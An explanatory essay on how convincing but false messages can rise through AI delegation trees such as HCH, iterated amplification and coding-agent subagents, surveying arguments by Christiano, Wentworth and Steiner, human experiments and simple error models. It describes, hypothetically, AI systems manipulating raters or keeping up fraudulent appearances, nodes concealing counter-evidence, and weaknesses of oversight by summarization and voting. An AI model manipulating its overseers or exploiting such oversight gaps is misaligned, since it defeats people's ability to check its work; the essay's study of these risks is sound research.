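# How persuasive but false messages can win in deep delegation trees

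## Delegation trees and the ways an answer can go wrong on the way up

A delegation tree is a system for answering a question that is too big for its recipient to answer alone. The recipient splits the question among helpers, who may split their parts again. Everyone who delegates combines the answers they get back into a single answer for whoever asked them. Large organisations have always worked roughly like this. Each person or AI model in the tree is a node. Depth is the number of layers, and branching is the number of helpers each node consults. Since about 2016, AI safety researchers have studied delegation trees as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided, and as of 2026 several AI products routinely build small trees. Critics worry that a tree made entirely of honest nodes could still deliver a false answer if that answer is the convincing one.

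### One question in three layers

Suppose a health official has to decide whether a region's clinics should offer a new migraine drug. (The drug and its trials are invented.) The official is the top node and has only one afternoon, so instead of reading the medical literature, the official asks one helper whether the drug works, another whether it is safe, and a third what it would cost. The first helper finds three trials and asks three more helpers to read one each. The safety and cost helpers also split their questions among three helpers each. The resulting tree has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 nodes, with a depth of three and a branching factor of three.

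The nodes at the bottom answer first. One reads a forty-page trial report. Patients on the drug had about as many migraines as patients on a placebo, except in one small subgroup, which did somewhat better. The node writes, "The drug may help some patients," which is a fair summary. The helper above receives that sentence and two others of similar length, on trials the helper has not read, and writes a line or two for the official. The official reads three such reports and decides.

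Nobody above the bottom layer has seen a trial. Only the bottom nodes' answers have direct grounding, meaning a tie to something outside the chain of messages: the source text, data, an experiment, or a formal checker (a program that verifies a proof line by line). All other answers are connected to the evidence only through these. The point of the arrangement is that the official's reading load stays the same however large the tree becomes. A fourth layer would add 27 nodes and 27 new documents, and the official would still read three short reports. But the official cannot tell from the reports alone whether something important was lost on the way up.

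### Why anyone would supervise AI this way

To train an AI model, developers need a way to score its work. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can judge whether a picture shows a cat. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can understand enough of such a task to judge whether the AI did it well. Waiting to see how a transit system turns out would take ten years for each data point.

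Christiano and colleagues propose splitting a judgment into smaller questions. To compare two transit designs, a person might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness splits into questions about particular groups of riders, likely capacity and how often the system will break down, and the question about capacity splits again into current usage and bottlenecks. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) breaks a network-security task down to whether one line in a log file looks suspicious, which a person can judge. The method assumes that people can see how a task divides, that they can do the smallest pieces themselves and that the pieces can be usefully recombined. The improvement from combining them can be small. Christiano and colleagues consider it enough to learn from if ten copies of a model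 together do 10% better than one copy.

The purest version of the idea is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post from 2016, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018) imagines a person called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if Hugh had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, without end. If every copy simply forwards the question, no copy ever answers it. The process can finish if each copy answers what it can and passes on only smaller questions. In a commenter's mathematical example, Hugh cannot prove a conjecture but could if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he sends those to copies. The copy working on A wants three lemmas of its own, and the copy working on the first of them sees a proof and sends it back up. Another commenter asked what a finite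 version could do with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day of thinking each. A tree of that size holds about 1.1 billion copies of Hugh. Christiano guessed that it was in the range of getting from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people are less optimistic.

Nobody can hire a billion Hughs, so iterated amplification approximates them by training a model to imitate the tree, then building a new tree from that model. In the version that Christiano and colleagues tested, an expert breaks a question into subquestions, gives them to copies of a model, and uses the replies to write an answer. The model trains on these questions and answers until it can produce in one step roughly what the expert and the helpers produced together, and copies of the improved model become the helpers for the next round. At first the model answers at random, so the expert has to ignore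 it. It soon learns to answer questions that the expert can answer alone, then questions that split into those, and each round in effect adds a layer to the tree. The trained model answers directly, without running the tree, and may reach its answer by a quite different route.

The experiments used five toy puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network of points, and a hand-written algorithm split the questions instead of a person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while direct training needed tens of millions of solved examples. These results are decent evidence that the training loop is stable but hardly any evidence about persuasion, because the answers were numbers and points on a graph, so one wrong answer couldn't be more eloquent than another. Accuracy slipped a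 little with each added layer, even though the smallest questions were answered correctly from the puzzle's data, because a right answer at one depth requires several right answers at the depth below.

In the explainer *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra is more open than most about what the scheme assumes. In Cotra's example, a human personal assistant delegates the meeting schedule, the lunch order and the budget to separate copies of a model. Cotra argues that because each copy behaves as a human assistant would, one can hope that the whole system tries to serve the client's interests. Cotra lists this as one of the properties that must hold for the method to work, and does not claim to have shown that it does. The dispute over delegation trees is largely about whether a system made of well-behaved copies will itself behave well.

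### Trees in use in 2026

Working systems use the same structure for a more practical reason, which is that a model can attend to only so much text at once. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, explains that a session becomes less reliable as it fills up with test logs and exploration notes. The main model therefore hands side tasks to subagents, which are other instances of a model that do the reading in separate sessions and send back a summary. Anthropic's research tool does this with web searches. The company wrote of the tool that the "essence of search is compression", in a passage the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog.

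For some time most such trees had only two layers. In June 2026 a release of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code let subagents spawn other subagents, with a cap of five levels (Anthropic, 2026). The default limit is now three layers below the main conversation, and up to 20 subagents may run at once. An ordinary subagent sees a task description written by the model above it and some standing instructions, but none of the conversation that led to the task. Anthropic explains that in a terminal session, only the top-level subagent's summary returns to the user. The open-source agent OpenClaw allows five layers by default. These trees are shallow compared with HCH, but three layers are enough to leave the user several steps away from the evidence.

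Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* presents this distance as both the benefit and the drawback. The developer receives synthesized findings instead of raw files, but is one more layer removed from the work. The guide also recommends using subagents for checking, because a reviewer who has not seen the earlier discussion does not inherit its blind spots. This is a real advantage of delegation trees and should be weighed in any argument against them.

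Recursive summarization handles long documents in a similar way. A model summarizes parts of a text, then summarizes the summaries, until one is left. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic uses layered summaries for oversight, to watch for misuse of models that operate a computer. Sumers and colleagues call the work early research with room to improve.

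### Noise, transmission bias and selection

In the earlier migraine drug example, the sentence "The drug may help some patients" can go wrong in at least three ways as it moves up the delegation tree.

Noise is random error in passing on a message, with no preferred direction. One node changes "some patients" to "many patients", another changes it to "few", and another confuses the drug with one that has a similar name. If a hundred nodes copied the sentence independently, their errors would go in different directions, and anyone who compared the copies could mostly work out the original.

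Transmission bias is a tendency to change messages in the same direction each time they are retold, for example by dropping doubts. "The drug may help some patients" becomes "The drug helps some patients", then "The drug helps patients", then "The drug works". Each step is small and looks like good editing. Comparing a hundred copies would not reveal the mistake, because they would all share it.

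With selection, nobody need alter a word. Selection is the choice of which of several competing messages to pass on, so it needs at least two messages, and branching supplies them. Say the helper in the middle of the tree holds these reports on the three trials:

- "The drug may help some patients."
- "On average, no difference from placebo."
- "Three patients stopped having migraines altogether, and clinics need to hear about this now."

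The helper can send up only one line, so it sends the last one. Every word that reaches the official is copied faithfully from something a node at the bottom wrote, but the original sentence never arrives, and proofreading can't recover it.

The report about the three patients has higher memetic fitness than its rivals, meaning that those who receive it are more likely to pass it on, whether or not it is true. Even a careful, honest helper might well favour it, thinking that news of three recoveries was what the official most needed to know. As an extreme case, a commenter on paulfchristiano's post imagined a "universal answer" to any question, which brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. The reply conceded that if questions can refer back to one another in circles, the definition of HCH allows more than one solution, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

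Real summaries do all of this at once. A node that condenses three sentences into one selects, rewords and makes mistakes, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which of these caused the harm.

### Persuasive and accurate

A message is persuasive if the node that reads it tends to accept it, and accurate if it matches the world. The two usually go together. A copy of Hugh who receives a proof of a lemma can follow it line by line, and is convinced because the proof is right. A medical report that identifies its trial, gives the number of patients and states its limits will usually persuade a careful reader more than a bare assertion does, and is also more likely to be true. If persuasiveness and accuracy always went together, each layer would filter out weaker claims, and deep trees would be more trustworthy than shallow ones. Christiano and colleagues draw some of their optimism from human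 organisations, which often outperform individuals even though their members have career interests and rivalries that copies of a model trained only to solve the problem in front of them should not have.

Problems start when the reader cannot check an answer. "Three patients stopped having migraines altogether" is striking, but how strongly it supports the drug depends on how many patients on the placebo also stopped, which the reader isn't told. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar gap in the training of AI systems. User satisfaction is easy to measure and may be a good stand-in for long-term benefit to society, but a system that learns to maximize it might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. Their example shows how a measure that tracks quality in ordinary use can stop tracking it once a system is strongly optimized for that measure. It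 is hypothetical and concerns an agent under training, so it does not show that the same happens to messages in a delegation tree.

It is much less obvious whether a tree of honest nodes pushes that hard. In an extra layer, every message is retold and has to compete once more, so a vivid falsehood might beat a dull truth. But the layer also adds a reader who may notice that something is off and go back to the trial. Which effect is larger presumably depends on what the nodes can check and what they tend to believe when they can't. The question is therefore under what conditions depth makes a convincing falsehood more likely to reach the top.

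## The argument that a tree of honest helpers selects for persuasive falsehoods

In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that a large enough delegation tree will tend to send up whatever is most convincing, true or not, however well its members behave. The argument came up in the discussion under a polemic in which Wentworth renamed HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". Wentworth called the polemic a one-sided rant and said that a considered view would usually be kinder. Defenders of HCH point out that everyone in the tree is trying to help, unlike the staff of a real bureaucracy. Wentworth replied that most real bureaucrats are decent people who are also trying to help, and that selection shapes what an organisation does regardless of what its members intend. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI safety, couldn't see how this would apply to copies of a single person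 and asked for an example.

### From one odd message to the top of the tree

In Wentworth's example, a node far down the tree ignores its question and sends back a message arguing that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. In the migraine tree, a node asked about side effects in one of the safety reports might write, "Before deciding anything, the official has to know that the manufacturer is hiding deaths," and add three paragraphs of plausible reasoning. The helper above finds the reasoning convincing. A conscientious helper is unlikely to leave out such a warning and report only that 4% of patients felt dizzy, so the helper passes it up the tree.

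In a tree of 13 nodes this will almost never happen, but Wentworth has enormous trees in mind. If one node in a million sends up a message like this, the tree of 1.1 billion Hughs will produce about 1,100 of them, each with its own urgent claim and argument. Nodes higher up that receive several of these messages have to choose which to forward, and they forward the more compelling ones. The official might end up reading the most compelling message that any of a billion people happened to write, although none of them set out to write it.

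For this to work, four things have to be true:

- A small but real fraction of nodes send up messages of this kind.
- Readers who find such a message convincing forward it, even if it crowds out the answer to their question.
- How convincing a message is depends partly on things other than its truth, and readers can't check enough to tell the difference.
- The number of messages grows exponentially with depth, so the best of them will be very convincing indeed.

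The exponential growth is arithmetic. The rest are empirical claims about how people or models behave, and Wentworth gives no measurements for them. The fittest messages rise almost by definition. The substantive claim is that fitness is an unreliable guide to truth, and that it is least reliable among the extreme winners of a very large contest.

The claim about forwarding looks easiest to attack. A node in HCH has a narrow question and limited time, and it could discard any reply that doesn't answer the question. But an off-topic message is occasionally the most important thing anyone in the tree has found, and this rule would discard it too. If the manufacturer really is hiding deaths, for example, the official should hear about it. The rule also doesn't stop a message that answers the question but is more compelling than it should be, like the earlier report about the three patients.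 Such messages are probably the more serious problem, because no simple rule catches them.

Nobody in the example lies or means any harm. Wentworth compares this to "unconscious economics", the idea that competition can fill a market with firms that act as if they were chasing profit, even if nobody in them thinks about profit. This happens because firms that act otherwise go out of business.

Wentworth also doubts that the copies would be perfectly candid. Even people who share a goal tend by reflex to leave out evidence against their own answer. A report that omits this evidence is more convincing, so it gets passed further up the tree, and selection favours the concealment. Claims also rise when people get away with avoiding a test they expect to fail, or with blaming a failed prediction on someone else's subquestion. Even a little concealment among well-meaning people can therefore affect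 the answer at the top. Nobody has measured how much concealment such a tree would contain, either.

### Drift without a contest

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, raises a similar worry that doesn't depend on messages competing. Steiner pictures a person who receives a question, has two weeks to answer it and can consult simulated copies, who get two weeks of their own. The worry is that repeated retelling could drift toward a certain kind of message, called an attractor, and stay there. Steiner defines an attractor more exactly as a set of outputs, small compared with all possible outputs, such that a person who receives one member of the set produces an output that is also in the set. The empty message is an attractor if a person who receives nothing writes nothing. "Very sad text" might be one too, if reading it makes people write more of it. There could also be a good attractor,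 in which careful answers lead to more careful answers.

The definition suits a chain better than a tree. In a tree, each node handles a different question, and Steiner doubts that any small set of answers would survive all of them. Steiner therefore settles for "probable attractors", which people reproduce with high probability and which last for some number of layers. If each node has a 90% chance of keeping a sad answer sad, about half of the sad answers will still be sad seven layers up. If that probability rises toward 1 fast enough from layer to layer, the pattern can last indefinitely.

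An attractor lasts because it repairs itself. Every retelling changes a message a little, so anything that depends on exact wording soon breaks. Steiner's example of a poor attractor is a pattern of flashing lights that brainwashes viewers into passing it on, because one copying mistake would ruin it. A good joke can survive a clumsy retelling, since the next person sees what the joke was meant to be and tells it better. Steiner therefore expects the strongest attractors to look like "ordinary human nature, just turned up to 11". Candidates include a way of framing a problem that is hard to drop once suggested, a convincing case for working on something else, an apparent solution to the entire problem and a seductive conspiracy theory. Most of these aren't bad in themselves, but they last because of quirks of human psychology, which have little to do with good reasoning.

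In the terms of the migraine example, Wentworth mostly describes selection and Steiner mostly describes transmission bias. The difference matters because a tree in which every node consulted only one helper would have no rival messages to select among, but could still drift. Steiner has also argued that unhelpful attractors differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to fool a model. Attractors can appear without anyone looking for them, but changing how the system works is more likely to remove them than it is to remove adversarial examples.

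Looking harder for the truth may not help. Suppose the person at the top suspects their view of a philosophical question is stuck and asks the copies for any argument that might change it. Steiner thinks the copies will return attractors, because a wide search for arguments that change minds is also a search for messages that exploit how minds change. On questions without an outside test, this would limit how deep and adventurous a search could safely be.

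These ideas are speculative, as Steiner says. They matter only if retelling converges within the depth of the tree, and only if the attractors are few and large, since a vast number of tiny ones would give the drift no overall direction. One commenter objected that human research is also a process of people leaving notes for their future selves, so if a faithful imitation of researchers ends up somewhere strange, the researchers would have ended up there too. Steiner mostly accepted this but pointed out that copies are a psychological "monoculture", and that the messages between them carry far less than a person's memory carries from one day to the next. The commenter suggested using several different people instead of copies of one. This seems sensible, because a convincing mistake in an ordinary organisation may eventually reach someone who isn't convinced, whereas copies of Hugh would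 probably all find it convincing.

### Christiano's two problems

Christiano had written about closely related failures in posts from October 2016. The first concerns nodes that occasionally go wrong. If a node fails 1% of the time, consults ten copies of itself and can't recover from a single bad reply, the combination fails almost 10% of the time. With a hundred such calls, it fails about 63% of the time. Each round of delegation makes the system more capable but less reliable, and after several rounds failure can become almost certain even if the initial rate was tiny.

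Engineers deal with unreliable hardware by running a computation three times and taking the majority result. Christiano's "reliability amplification" adapts this to agents that have to make judgments. The system picks three agents, who talk for a while and each propose an action. Each agent then approves as many of the proposals as it likes, and the system chooses at random among those with the most approval. Two of the three agents will very rarely be bad, so the case that matters is one bad agent and two good ones. If the good agents can only guess which proposal is bad, the failure rate is the same as for a single agent, so the method helps only if they can recognize good proposals better than chance.

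Christiano says this also requires that the good agents be able to agree. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks an answer at random. If agents with different good answers can't converge on one, there may be no way to reduce the failure rate below 1%. Longer tasks are harder, because one agent's first step may make sense only as part of a plan that the others don't know. The agents have to build a shared plan, so that if one of three fails, the other two can carry on.

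The agents' abilities must also be roughly balanced. A bad agent that is much cleverer than the others can steer their choice among their own proposals toward failures too subtle for them to foresee. And arguing takes time the agents could have spent on the problem, which makes each of them less capable. Christiano thought the gains from arguing would plausibly outweigh this loss, but he was not sure. If reliability amplification worked poorly, cascading failures could well defeat the attempt to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

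A reader objected that voting relies on independent failures, so three identical agents are no better than one. Christiano answered that the method covers only agents that go bad occasionally, whatever the input, and that inputs that make a good agent go bad are a separate problem. Persuasive falsehoods are such inputs. An argument that wrongly convinces one Hugh will probably convince the other two, making the vote unanimous.

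The second post is about "security amplification", which means making such inputs harder and harder to find. Christiano proposed a method called meta-execution, in which no node reads the whole input. Each node handles a small piece and refers to the rest without reading it. For example, a node might have to decide how to answer "does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" without seeing what the brackets contain. There is little to mislead the node because it never sees the eloquent version.

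Christiano's hardest case is the "unreasonably compelling argument", which would convince readers without giving them good grounds for belief. Christiano assumes that people usually become more accurate by listening to other people's arguments. Arguments from minds more powerful than ours might not have this effect, and at the extreme they might convince people of almost anything. The suggested safeguard is to look at how the reader became convinced. If a summary of the steps would not strike a reader as a good reason to change their mind, something went wrong. In the migraine case, the summary would be "Three patients recovered, so the drug works." Most people would spot the problem more easily in that summary than in the vivid original.

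But an argument might convince a reader, and the account of how the reader became convinced might also look sound, as might the account of examining that account, and so on. Christiano calls this a fixed point. Fooling the system would never be harder than finding this argument, however many times the designers amplified security. Christiano struggled to think of a plausible example and wondered whether an argument that survived every re-examination should count as unreasonable.

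This is only partly reassuring, because surviving many examinations is weaker evidence when the examiners are all the same person than when they have different blind spots. Christiano later added a note that meta-execution can't work on its own, though the general approach still seemed plausible. One critic had a more basic worry, that the method protects individual nodes but leaves the whole system open to attack. A tree of this kind can apparently carry out any computation, so a hostile input might set up a harmful computation spread across many nodes, none of which sees anything wrong.

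In a separate exchange about iterated amplification, Christiano, who invented the idea, listed "memetic" selection among the pressures that could turn a tree of people against its purpose, and said the problem still needed work. He and the idea's critics therefore agree that the pressure exists, but disagree about how strong it is and whether a designer can contain it.

### Whether a tree of copies resembles an organisation

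Much of Wentworth's case relies on experience of real organisations, and Dai thought that two differences between them and HCH might undermine the comparison. Real people have different interests, even if most are consciously trying to help, and they are expensive, so organisations have to economise on them. Economists' explanations of why firms exist and where inefficiencies come from nearly all assume conflicting interests, and most of the inefficiencies disappear without that assumption. Dai therefore questioned why shared goals and unlimited free labour would not be enough. Dai wasn't defending HCH, and was sceptical of it for other reasons too, but thought Wentworth was too confident.

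Wentworth answered that startups of about 20 people still had plenty of coordination problems, even though everyone basically wanted the same thing. Another commenter described a shared house during the covid pandemic. The housemates trusted one another's honesty completely but still spent hours each week negotiating rules, because they didn't know how much an outing was worth to someone else. They stopped negotiating when they had each person pay the house $1 for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. Dai replied that tedious negotiation may not matter much in a tree with endless free labour.

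That exchange is mostly about whether a tree would get things done. Shared goals help more narrowly with persuasion, by removing the motive to write a manipulative message. They don't stop an honest reader from finding a false message convincing, which is all Wentworth's example requires.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the selection worry was relevant and could become a major problem for schemes like HCH. But Shah didn't think there was great real-world evidence that this effect alone makes teams of agents not worth having, and saw several reasons for hope. Identical agents should have less politics. Designers could work out an elaborate protocol once and give it to every copy, whereas a human organisation has to train each new employee. A hundred rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would approximate a bureaucracy of 2^100 (about 10^30) agents, which could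 use strategies unavailable to any human institution.

Wentworth accepted the point about protocols and wanted people to test it. The point about size was less persuasive, since real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Size may even count against Shah, because a tree of 10^30 nodes has far more messages to select among. Protocols look more promising. For instance, a designer could require every copy to report the best evidence against its own answer, though Wentworth would presumably object that some copies might do this halfheartedly.

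Joe Collman suspected that HCH's weak point was its lack of frequent empirical grounding. Collman asked Wentworth to imagine people in a science lab who could run experiments on a good share of their subquestions, and asked whether memetic selection would also cripple large civilisations. Wentworth made large concessions in reply. An experimental channel would make Wentworth much more optimistic, and even without one the situation wasn't hopeless, because background knowledge already supplies a great deal of evidence about the world. Wentworth expected a tree of John Wentworths to politely refuse and return something like "lol nope", but thought a looser society of them, with small teams, forums and bounties, would probably be fine. Memetic selection in particular probably wouldn't cripple that society, because its members would be watching for it.

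Wentworth was not confident of this, and was much more pessimistic about most other people. Wentworth noted that nearly everyone believes a bureaucracy of copies of themselves would avoid the usual failures, and that most of them are probably wrong. Wentworth also thinks memetic selection already damages civilisation significantly.

These concessions weaken the claim that selection favors persuasive falsehoods whatever people intend. If readers who know about the danger can resist it, then a message's fitness depends partly on its readers, and training or choosing them could reduce the fitness of persuasive falsehoods. The size of that reduction is an empirical question, and the participants had only intuitions about it.

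### Two experiments with people

Wentworth's polemic cited one experiment, which used a web app called Relay, as evidence that people split up problems badly. Ought (2018), a research organisation that studied ways of dividing up thinking tasks, describes Relay as a deliberately minimal tool. It gave each person a strict time limit but otherwise didn't force anyone to break the problem into parts.

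In *Solving math problems by relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe an experiment in which 103 programmers volunteered to work on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematics and code. It ran from September to November 2018. The first player had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. The next player, who had not seen any of the work before, then took over, and so on until someone found the answer, which the website could check automatically. A player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per puzzle. The relay players started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours on the puzzles, an average of 72 minutes each, but the effort was uneven, and only 25 puzzles had chains of more than five people.

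One player remembered opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes using the whole ten minutes to read. Players made more progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain, with 41 players, failed at least partly because of a one-line bug that remained until the last player because it was hard to find in ten minutes.

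Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay than alone, and they made no rigorous comparison. Goldhaber later added that the problem might be the puzzles, the teams or the software, and that he could not conclude much about the larger question. Shah had predicted before anyone played that a hard puzzle would go very badly with ten-minute turns, but he would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns.

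The result is poor evidence about persuasive falsehoods, whatever it implies about splitting up work. The players formed a single line, so nobody had to choose between reports from rival helpers. The website rejected wrong answers, however convincing they looked. The bug came closest to being a falsehood that survived many retellings, but it lasted because it was hard to see, not because anyone found it attractive.

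A later experiment by Ought (2020) comes closer. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, and built an argument for it from subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against each step. Judges rated single steps without seeing the review or the rest of the argument, and the system accepted a claim only if every step looked valid. The analysis covered 49 claims, 25 of them false.

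Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two layers of argument and the most favourable scoring rule, the system accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one false one. But Ought chose that rule after seeing the data, and under another reasonable rule the system accepted nine false claims. In eight of those nine cases, judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. These seem to support the claim, but the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not directly show that evidence was missing, because they could answer only with quotations.

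This fits Wentworth's suspicion that leaving things out helps a claim to rise. Judges also leaned toward belief, giving most steps average ratings above 50%, including steps that supported false claims. But checking one step at a time did expose some falsehoods. Judges rated a step as very weak in nine of the arguments for false claims and in one of the arguments for true claims. Because the experts built the false arguments on purpose, the experiment shows what can get past honest readers but not how often honest helpers would write such arguments. It also doesn't show whether depth helps or hurts. Accuracy was 69% with two layers of argument and 65% with one, a difference Ought did not consider meaningful.

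## How error, bias and selection add up over many layers

Wentworth gave no figures for how quickly a tree becomes less reliable as it gets deeper. We can calculate some with a small model, although its inputs are illustrative rather than measured. The model assumes that the official's question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the migraine drug works, and d is the number of handoffs between a bottom node and the top. The 13-node tree has d = 2, because a helper reads the bottom node's answer and the official reads the helper's.

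### Noise and bias along one path

Suppose each handoff flips the answer with probability e. Two flips cancel out, so the answer arrives right if the number of flips is even. The probability of this is

1/2 + (1 − 2e)^d / 2

With e = 2%, the answer is right about 83% of the time after ten handoffs, 72% after twenty, and 51% after a hundred, which is barely better than a coin toss. The mathematician John von Neumann derived the same formula in *Probabilistic Logics* (1956) for a memory circuit whose parts sometimes misfire. He pointed out that the output of a long chain is more irrelevant than wrong, because it no longer depends on the input.

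Transmission bias pushes errors in one direction. If each handoff turns a "no" into a "yes" with probability 2%, and never the reverse, a true "no" survives with probability 0.98^d, which is 82% after ten handoffs, 67% after twenty and 13% after a hundred. Over ten handoffs this is hardly worse than noise, but a very long chain will report "yes" almost regardless of the truth. An official who knew the direction of the bias could allow for it, since any "no" that reached the top would have to be genuine.

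### What voting can repair

Von Neumann also analysed the three-way majority vote that Christiano's scheme adapts. In a tree, each reader would put the same question to three helpers. If each helper is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. The reader then flips the result with probability e, so the error after the handoff is

e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³)

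With e = 2% and perfect answers at the bottom, the error is 2% after one handoff, 2.11% after two and about 2.13% after three or more. Nearly all of that error comes from the last reader's own mistakes, which no other readers can outvote.

This works only if e is below 1/6, or about 17%. Above that level, each reader adds more error than the vote removes, and the answer eventually becomes no better than a coin toss, as before. Von Neumann's argument for 1/6 was heuristic, but *Broadcasting on Bounded Degree DAGs* (2018) proves that it is the exact cutoff for one kind of large random network. For circuits in general, von Neumann could guarantee success only with e below 0.73%. The construction also roughly triples in size with each layer, which he considered impractical. Using three copies of every helper would enlarge the 13-node migraine tree to 91 nodes.

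The formula also requires independent errors. Without independence, von Neumann could show only that the error is at most e + 3p, which allows the error to grow at every step. Suppose that with probability r the three helpers act as one, as three Hughs might when the same argument fools them all, and that otherwise they err independently. If r is 50% and e is still 2%, the error settles at 4.4% instead of 2.1%, and the cutoff for e falls from 16.7% to 10%. If r is 90%, the error settles at 30% and the cutoff is only 2.4%. At 100% the three helpers are no better than one, which is the weakness the reader of Christiano's voting scheme pointed out. Transmission bias is a likely source of such shared errors.

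### When readers prefer the false message

Suppose readers are w times as likely to forward a false message as a true one. The odds that a message is false then multiply by w at each handoff. If 5% of the bottom nodes' messages are false, the odds start at 1 to 19. If w is 1.2, a preference that would be hard to notice by watching a single reader, ten handoffs multiply the odds by about 6.2 and raise the false share to about 25%. Twenty handoffs multiply the odds by about 38 and raise the false share to about 67%.

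This calculation assumes that readers choose from a large pool. A reader who holds only b reports has less to choose from. While falsehoods are rare, a false report usually competes with b − 1 true ones, and the false share grows at each handoff by a factor of

g = bw / (w + b − 1)

For w = 1.2 and three reports, g is 1.125 instead of 1.2. The false share then reaches about 15% after ten handoffs and 36% after twenty.

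Wentworth's example is at the other extreme. If every reader forwards the message about hidden deaths, w is effectively infinite and g equals b, so a single bad leaf is enough to get a falsehood to the top. With three helpers per node and six handoffs, the tree has 3^6 = 729 leaves. If each leaf has a 0.1% chance of producing a falsehood that every reader forwards, the probability that one reaches the top is 1 − 0.999^729, or about 52%. A seventh handoff raises this to about 89%.

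The table gives the illustrative chance that the answer at the top is false in the less extreme cases.

| Process | 5 handoffs | 10 handoffs | 20 handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, e = 2%, one path | 9% | 17% | 28% |
| One-way bias, 2%, true answer "no" | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| Noise, e = 2%, majority of three independent helpers | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Selection, w = 1.2, 5% false at the bottom, large pool | 12% | 25% | 67% |
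| Selection, w = 1.2, 5% false at the bottom, three reports per reader | 9% | 15% | 36% |

The error rate depends heavily on whether a node weighs all its reports or passes on the most persuasive one. If 0.1% of bottom answers are false, one majority vote among three independent helpers cuts that to about 0.0003%, not counting the reader's own errors. If the node instead forwards the most persuasive of the three reports, and a false report always wins, the rate rises to about 0.3%, a thousand times the rate with voting. But voting needs several answers to the same question, and each helper in the migraine tree was asked a different one.

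The closest published theory concerns a bit that is copied down a tree, where each copy flips with probability e and an observer at the bottom tries to infer the original. Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2018), in *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs*, restate the classic result that when every node has b children, the observer can do better than guessing at any depth if b(1 − 2e)² > 1. With three children per node, this condition requires e to be below about 21%.

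Hopkins and Li (2024), in *Adversarially-Robust Inference on Trees via Belief Propagation*, ask what happens if someone tampers with the bottom layer. Random tampering at a low fixed rate does little harm. An adversary who chooses which answers to change can make the original unrecoverable by changing a fraction that shrinks exponentially with depth. A weaker adversary can change only answers picked by chance, and the observer can cope with this if the signal is strong and the rate is low. An honest tree probably resembles this last case most, since its errors turn up in random places even if some happen to be very persuasive. The result is encouraging, but it assumes an observer who weighs every answer in the bottom layer, which the official can't do in one afternoon.

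### Checks at each layer

Suppose each reader catches and discards a share c of the false messages before choosing what to forward. The growth factor becomes g(1 − c), and false messages that start out rare die out if this factor is below 1. Similarly, an epidemic fades when each case causes fewer than one new case on average.

In a large pool the condition is w(1 − c) < 1, so when w = 1.2, catching slightly more than one falsehood in six is enough. If the false message always wins, the condition becomes b(1 − c) < 1, which is much harder to meet. Readers with three helpers then have to catch more than two thirds of falsehoods, and readers with ten helpers more than 90%. The branching that makes very broad trees powerful therefore also means that their checks must catch a larger share of falsehoods.

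A check that is too weak to stop the growth can still delay it. If readers with three helpers catch half of all irresistible falsehoods, the chance that one reaches the top after six handoffs falls from 52% to 1.1%. In a deeper tree the chance would rise again, eventually levelling off near 76%. Even a check that stops the growth can't bring the false share to zero if every layer adds new errors. If each layer adds 0.1 percentage points and the growth factor is 0.9, the share levels off near 1%.

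If readers also throw out a share f of true messages, the growth factor in a large pool rises to w(1 − c)/(1 − f). Readers who reject true and false messages at the same rate (f = c) leave the factor at w, the same as if they rejected nothing.

In these formulas, c is the share of falsehoods a reader catches among those that have already got past the readers below. With identical readers, it could be close to zero. If Hugh catches half of all false messages and the other half always fool him, the first layer of Hughs removes the half they can catch, and later layers remove nothing. With w = 1.2 in a large pool, falsehoods return to their original share in about four handoffs.

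### The best of many messages

Wentworth's argument also relies on the number of messages in a large tree, but the persuasiveness of the best message grows far more slowly than that number. If persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the best of N independent messages is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. That is 3.6 for the 729 bottom nodes above (the approximation is about half a standard deviation too high at this size) and 6.4 for the billion Hughs at the bottom of Christiano's ten-level tree. Because N = b^d, the formula equals √(2d ln b), so doubling the depth d raises this distance by only 41%.

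This also makes a constant w look pessimistic. If each message has a fixed persuasiveness and readers always choose the most persuasive one, every message that gets far up the tree is already persuasive, and any advantage falsehoods have shrinks from one layer to the next. But the bell curve may be too optimistic. If a few messages are vastly more compelling than the rest, as the "universal answer" that brainwashes its readers would be, the most persuasive message's lead grows much faster as the tree grows.

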